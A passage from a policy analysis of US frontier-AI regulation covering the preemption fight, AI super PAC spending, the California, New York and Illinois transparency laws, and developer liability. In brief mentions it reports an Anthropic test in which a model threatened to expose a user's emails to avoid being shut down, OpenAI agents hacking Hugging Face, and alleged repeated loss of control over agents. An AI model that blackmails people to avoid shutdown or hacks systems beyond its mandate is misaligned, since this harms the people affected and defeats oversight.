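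To support his case, he cited a test by his own company, Anthropic, in which its newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the user dropped a plan to shut the model down.

The transparency law would have required little new from Anthropic, since the company already published most of this information, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Opposing the freeze went further against the company's interests. Anthropic stood to save as much as its competitors from ten years without state AI laws, and it was publicly fighting part of the president's most important bill. Amodei's opposition is therefore better evidence of his willingness to accept binding rules than the law he proposed.

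The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI's position on the final text is less clear. Lehane had asked for preemption in March, but only of rules on frontier models, and only for companies that cooperated with the government. The moratorium would have covered almost every use of AI and required no cooperation.

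Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the freeze with Cruz, then abandoned it because she feared it would still weaken protections for children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the freeze. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Many of the objections concerned children, artists and states' rights more than catastrophe. Still, the defeat directly affected frontier developers, since California passed SB 53 less than three months later.

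### The December 2025 order and the attempts of 2026

By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing a new push in Washington against state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). By then, five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI laws. Late in the year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

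President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law, and even OpenAI had conceded in its March submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The order therefore worked indirectly. It created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and directed officials to draft a preemption bill. The bill was supposed to leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

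The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move towards preemption since then. It maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a legislature from passing a law even if the federal government would lose the case.

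On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and create a "minimally burdensome national standard". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, which quotes these phrases, found the document thin on details. The framework relied on existing agencies instead of a new regulator, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) notes that it also covered liability protections and that the administration wanted a law by the end of the year. The framework would override state laws while requiring almost nothing of frontier developers in return.

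On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more balanced draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but also required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its audit requirement was stricter than that of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, which would have required one audit a year.

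The draft still drew opposition from labour unions and consumer advocates, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that it did too little about "the dangers of advanced AI". The critics had different concerns. People worried about biased hiring software could lose a state protection and gain nothing from an audit of OpenAI. Those worried about catastrophe had to weigh two audits a year against three years without new state safety laws.

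That same month, Anthropic wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, which included compulsory independent testing and government power to block dangerous releases, according to Quartz. This was a tougher condition than Amodei's in 2025, when a disclosure law would have been enough. Observers can compare the condition with Anthropic's later actions. A draft bill the company circulated later in the year would have overridden some state laws. By late November Congress had passed no preemption law, so the state laws remained in force.

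### Company money and personal money

Political spending is also evidence of what companies and executives will pay to get. Most of the money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

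Press reports often treat an executive's donation as the company's. For example, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the super PACs as "backed by OpenAI", but the reported donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Unlike company money, a personal gift is evidence about the donor rather than about what the company's leadership has approved.

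| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | At least $25 million together |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | A super PAC in the Public First network | $1 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action, a non-profit | $40 million |
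| Meta | Company | Its own super PACs | $65 million planned |

Anthropic gave its $40 million in two equal parts, in February and July 2026 (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that the company prohibited spending its money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives $20 million for advocacy can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Amodei's own gift, which Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported in July, had no publicly known condition of this kind and was much smaller than the Brockmans' donations.

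Meta concentrated on state politics. In August and September 2025 it announced one super PAC for California and another for the rest of the country, and it later added more. The super PACs support state legislative candidates who are friendly to the technology industry. An analyst told CIO Dive that the "sphere of influence" for AI policy had moved from Washington to the states. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million. The spending is consistent with Meta's request for fewer state rules, and it does not look hypocritical, because Zuckerberg had never joined the warnings of extinction.

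Companies also pay for lobbying. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two AI companies together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia. Lobbying totals don't show which duties a company supported or opposed, so they are much less informative than the election spending.

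### What the money bought

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, more than 40% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

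Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters rejected regulation. Leading the Future may also have wanted to deter other state legislators, who could see that writing an AI safety law might bring millions of dollars of advertising against them. The deterrent would work only if Bores lost. Public First's spending gave legislators some reassurance that they might also get support.

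The donors' attack on Bores went well beyond Anthropic's criticism of how SB 1047 was drafted. Spending millions to keep a bill's author out of Congress punishes the attempt to regulate without changing the bill's wording. This is fairly strong evidence that Leading the Future's main donors, including OpenAI's president, Brockman, do not want states to write such laws. It is weaker evidence about Altman, who leads OpenAI but is not among the reported major donors.

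The networks became more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats, where a donation can earn a future lawmaker's goodwill but seldom changes the result. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

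AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure because it includes the cryptocurrency industry. By White's count the morning after the vote, the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then.

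These losses probably owed more to the national swing to the Democrats than to candidates' views on preemption, so they don't show that the money was useless. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger about data centres. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including those whom Public First backed. In October Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was judging its results, and his remark left open whether he shared the donors' aim of overriding state laws.

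## The transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model and take effect in January 2027. All three laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but let them decide most of its contents.

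### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the compute threshold that SB 1047 used. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators
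- follow that framework, and explain any material change publicly within 30 days
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

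A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escape control.

The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or their superiors. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

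SB 53 mainly turns some voluntary commitments into binding obligations. Meta and OpenAI had both said in 2025 that they would halt development of a model that became too dangerous. If a company puts such a promise in its framework and breaks it, the Attorney General can sue for a fine of up to $1 million. But the company can weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification.

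### What the laws leave out

The table compares the final text of each law with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm, backed by damages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
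| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The difference is large in the earlier example, where a gang uses an altered open-weight model to cause a $600 million blackout. Under SB 1047, a careless developer could have owed damages and a penalty of up to $15 million. Under SB 53, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the attack, because the damage is below $1 billion and nobody is hurt. It would risk a fine only if it had broken its own framework or another disclosure rule. The grid's owner could still sue for negligence, since SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place.

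Wiener's bill was stronger in the summer of 2025 than in its final version. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They removed yearly outside audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The final version passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

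### How New York's bill changed after it passed

The RAISE Act was cut back more than SB 53, and the cuts came after both houses of the legislature had approved it. The version passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It also covered some cheaper models trained on the output of a larger one.

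Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments she had negotiated with its sponsors. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the ban on deployment and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, reduced the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. They also replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The June text would have classed a laboratory that spends $200 million on training but sells nothing as a large developer, but the amended law does not.

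MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that California's wording replaced much of New York's original bill, though several provisions survived. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. This gives the law dedicated staff, which may matter more than the size of the fines.

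Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the changes as the result of industry pressure against sponsors who wanted stronger rules. After Hochul signed the law, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it while asking for a federal one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile a major donor to the super PAC network that later campaigned against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law.

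### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois restored one of the duties that California had dropped. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) adds that Illinois has stronger rules on internal whistleblower reports.

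An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework but does much less to fix a weak one, because compliance mostly means doing what the company has said it will do.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer is unlikely to give up that much business or to write a separate safety plan for each state, so the strictest of the three laws may in practice set a national minimum. Two federal proposals, one drafted by Anthropic, would each override all three laws if Congress passed it. A later section discusses these proposals.

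### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic was the only large frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. Its best argument was that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals.

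In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) proposed on OpenAI's behalf that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it either signed a framework like the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it already had a federal agreement to test its models. Lehane argued that the proposal would avoid duplication, and that federal agencies could run tests involving sensitive information that a state could not.

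The European half of this proposal was reasonable, since the Code's safety chapter is in some ways stricter than SB 53. The federal half would have left a large gap, because agreements with the federal testing centre were voluntary and a company could have negotiated one that required no published framework or incident reports. The argument about testing also did not apply to SB 53, which did not require California to test anything.

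Lawmakers accepted a small part of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. A developer that does so violates SB 53 if it breaks the federal rules.

Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. Trade associations did most of the public arguing. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. Those three groups made several objections in a joint letter:

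- A revenue threshold misses small companies with dangerous models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.
- The original developer should not be responsible for a model that someone else has substantially changed.
- Quarterly summaries of internal risks could expose secrets to hackers or foreign governments.
- A $1 million fine is excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation first.

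The first objection has merit, and Newsom's expert group had warned against thresholds based on company size. But that objection supports a broader law, while the letter also called for lighter penalties and narrower responsibilities. Membership of a trade association is weak evidence of what a company wants, since members often disagree. But membership lets a company benefit from the association's opposition without opposing a law under its own name.

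OpenAI had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but it changed its position after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom signed two bills that set criteria for bodies that verify AI safety and create a state register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. By then OpenAI was under investigation and had good reason to look cooperative, so this call is weaker evidence of willingness to accept binding obligations than it would have been a year earlier.

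### What a violation costs

The maximum fines are small even for the smallest company subject to them, and trivial for the largest. The table uses the $500 million revenue threshold for the former and the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for the latter (about $350 billion).

| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $350 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.0003% |
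| RAISE and SB 315, repeat violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.0009% |
| RAISE as first passed, repeat violation: $30 million | 6% | 0.009% |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |

Alphabet took in $1 million roughly every 90 seconds. Multiple violations could bring multiple fines, but even 50 fines of $1 million under SB 53 would cost Alphabet little more than an hour's revenue, and bad publicity would probably hurt it more.

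Supporting SB 53 therefore committed Anthropic to very little. By its own account, it already did most of what the bill required, and the bill would impose the same duties on its competitors. The endorsement is closer to the slogan in the first section's example than to the costly bill, and Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 is much better evidence of sincerity. Still, the other large developers could have endorsed SB 53 with as little sacrifice and did not. They may have worried that stricter laws could follow, or that they would have to deal with fifty states.

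### The first incidents

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of SB 53, and the law did not cover it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 1047 might have required a report. Wiener told Pho's publication, Mission Local, that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

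In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of a more straightforward violation, releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is right, it is the kind of failure SB 53 was written to punish. No fine under the law is publicly known so far.

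California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued it on 16 November under the state's much older public nuisance and unfair competition laws rather than SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

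Bonta alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If so, the state's attorney general had to seek details through an investigation despite a law meant to keep the state informed about dangerous incidents.

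### Disclosure as a first step

Supporters of the transparency laws can reply that disclosure makes stronger rules possible later. Newsom's expert group compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. If the law had forced those companies to publish their research, legislators could have acted sooner and smokers would have had better evidence in court. Similarly, a court deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care could compare its published framework with those of its competitors. A developer that had written down a danger would have difficulty claiming that nobody foresaw it.

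Bonta argues, as part of his case against OpenAI, that the company's public assurances about safe testing were misleading, so those assurances are now evidence against it. Illinois built on the California and New York laws and added an audit within a year. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

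But SB 53 keeps much of the most useful information out of public view. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's yearly report on incidents will not name the companies. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because they can be fined for breaking a specific promise but not for declining to make one. The lawsuit and Newsom's order both followed a hack that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report, so the hack probably did more than the disclosure rules to prompt them.

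## Liability for harm done with a company's models

The transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois leave compensation to ordinary tort law. Whether a developer has to pay for harm done with its model therefore depends mostly on rules that judges worked out for doctors, landlords and carmakers. Courts have only begun to apply those rules to AI, so developers still have a lot to gain or lose from new liability laws.

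### What a victim has to prove

In the earlier example, a gang alters an open-weight model and causes a $600 million blackout. To win a negligence case against the developer, the grid's owner would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the damage.

People generally have no duty to stop others from committing crimes. Open Casebook's *Duty to Control Others* includes an exception from 1976, when California's Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A company whose monitoring flags a customer planning an attack is in a position similar to the therapist's. A company that released an open-weight model usually isn't, because it doesn't know who downloaded the model. The grid's owner could argue instead that releasing the model was the developer's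 own act, and that everyone must take reasonable care not to endanger others by their own acts. A judge could reasonably accept or reject that argument.

The owner would also have to show that the attack was foreseeable, and the executives' own warnings would help show this. After Amodei's 2023 testimony about biological attacks, for example, Anthropic would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected one. Because public warnings carry some legal risk, they are slightly better evidence of sincerity than statements that carry no risk.

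Causation may be the hardest part. If the gang could have used another company's model just as easily, the developer's carelessness may have made no difference. The developer could also argue that it isn't responsible for someone else's deliberate crime. Courts often reject that argument when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar gets in.

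The owner could also sue under product liability. Under the basic rule in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for the injuries and property damage the defect causes. If the alleged defect is in the design, the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a model trained without detailed material on attacking power grids, would have been safer. Lawyers often call this strict liability, but proving what a sensible designer would have done differently is close to proving negligence. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

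Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, might defeat some claims before trial. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people can seldom sue Facebook over another user's post. The protection does not cover content the company helped to create, and a chatbot composes its own answers. A developer could reply that those answers derive from the user's prompt and other people's writing. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI, but courts have not settled the question.

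An early case involved Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The judge let most of a bereaved family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

### Charging for catastrophes in advance

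Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the existing rules are too weak for catastrophic risks. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish or deter.

Weil would fill the first gap with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for both because they are uncommon and dangerous even when done carefully. Chatbots are now common, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the comparison fits developing the models better than using them.

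Even under strict liability, a company can't pay more than it owns. Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes making developers pay for such risks early, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer with $20 billion in assets would lose only $2 million on average. Suppose the flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident first. Under Weil's approach, a court hearing the smaller case could award the $50 million plus about $10 billion in punitive damages. A 10% chance of paying $10 billion costs $1 billion on average, so the developer would have reason to spend up to about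 that much on fixing the flaw.

If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) talk announcement. Insurers would have a reason to check a developer's precautions before anything went wrong.

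The main practical difficulty is estimating the chance of catastrophe. If the court in the example put it at one in a million, the punitive damages would be $100 million, and at one in a thousand they would be $100 billion. Experts' estimates differ by at least a factor of a thousand, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation.

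Companies might also prevent the small accidents that trigger punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely, as Weil concedes in a discussion of his proposal. He wants the largest awards to follow accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is sensible in theory, but courts would also have to estimate how much preventing each accident would reduce that risk.

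Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. Weil has the better argument about incentives, but his opponents are probably right about the worst cases, because a catastrophe might come without a smaller accident first, and a regulator could act before either. The two positions are compatible in the short term, since nobody in this debate wants to take away victims' right to sue before regulation exists.

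### Bills to extend or limit liability

Lawmakers have proposed changes in both directions.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive, 2022 | Easier for victims to prove that a company's fault caused the harm | The Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| California SB 813, 2025 | Early versions gave developers of certified models a defence in court | Did not become law in 2025 |
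| RISE Act (US), June 2025 | Immunity for some errors when licensed professionals use AI | Still in committee in June 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US), September 2025 | Liability for carelessness, and strict liability for defects | No recorded vote by August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444, February 2026 | Immunity for catastrophes the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Returned to a Senate committee in May 2026 |
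| Hawley–Murphy bill (US), autumn 2026 | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress. It would let victims sue a developer in federal court for careless design or inadequate warnings. The developer would also be liable, even if it had taken all possible care, for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Obeying a safety law would count in the developer's favour but would not guarantee that it won. The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability.

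The bill might well make the developer pay in the blackout example. A developer would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change qualifies only if the developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. People routinely fine-tune open-weight models to stop them refusing requests, so the developer could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict. Two more senators became sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *S2937*.

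Hawley announced another bill in late September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed several attacks by their agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Hawley said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. The bill's criminal provisions may matter more, because existing hacking laws can require proof of intent, a test written for human offenders. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September and urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

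Hawley said that Altman had declined his invitation to the hearing. OpenAI replied that it had received the invitation only the Friday before, so his absence means little. The company said it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves open whether it would accept more liability. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

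The European directive would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made it easier to meet. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a proven breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. That would have helped victims who cannot see how a model works. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. Axel Voss, the MEP in charge of it, protested that only big technology companies would benefit from the withdrawal.

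A separate new EU law on product liability explicitly treats software as a product and covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability for defects, but only individuals can claim under it, so the owner of a power grid would still need to rely on national negligence law.

The RISE Act, from the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers in a much narrower set of cases. If a doctor relied on an AI product that gave the wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer. To qualify under the U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), the developer would have to publish the product's test results, known limits and governing instructions and keep them up to date, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Lummis's office said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional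 Responsibility* (2025) that the bill does not give blanket immunity. That is fair, because the patient could still sue the doctor and the bill would not protect a developer if a terrorist used its chatbot.

Under an early version of California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. That is better than letting a company qualify for that defence by publishing its own plan. But if developers could choose among certifiers, the certifiers would have a reason to be lenient.

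### The Illinois shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have protected developers from liability in the cases their leaders had warned about. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer would not have been liable for critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on the model.

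The definition of critical harm here differed from the one in SB 1047. It meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or act without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The threshold could have had the perverse effect of letting a developer owe less for causing more damage. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test that its competitors run, and its model then attacks a power grid on its own. If the damage is $900 million, the grid's owner can sue for negligence as usual. If the damage is $1.1 billion, the developer owes nothing unless someone can prove that it was reckless. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior as saying that the bill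 set the bar "very low". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

Most frontier developers could have qualified easily. A company that already had a similar protocol would meet the publication conditions if it agreed to follow the EU's safety code or made a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had proposed nearly the same two options to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf in August 2025. The overlap suggests OpenAI's ideas influenced the bill, but it does not show that the company wrote it.

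OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. In April 2026 it said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The Secure AI Project, which also opposed it, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026)).

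In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate on the company's behalf, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help to harmonise safety rules, and that it had said nothing about the safe harbor.

The bill's text makes this explanation hard to accept. Publishing a protocol was only a condition of the shield, so a developer that published nothing would have lost its protection but broken no rule. Without the shield, the bill would have contained almost nothing to support. OpenAI had also asked the White House for "liability protections" a year earlier. The reversal still matters, because the company is now on record against this kind of shield and later endorsed the stricter SB 315. SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Senate sent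 it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Anthropic gave up a possible benefit by opposing the bill, since the shield would have protected it too. But experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little. It supported a rival bill, SB 3261. Munis writes that this bill would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It would probably have burdened OpenAI more than Anthropic, because Anthropic does not allow children to use its chatbot.

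### What OpenAI has argued in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide.

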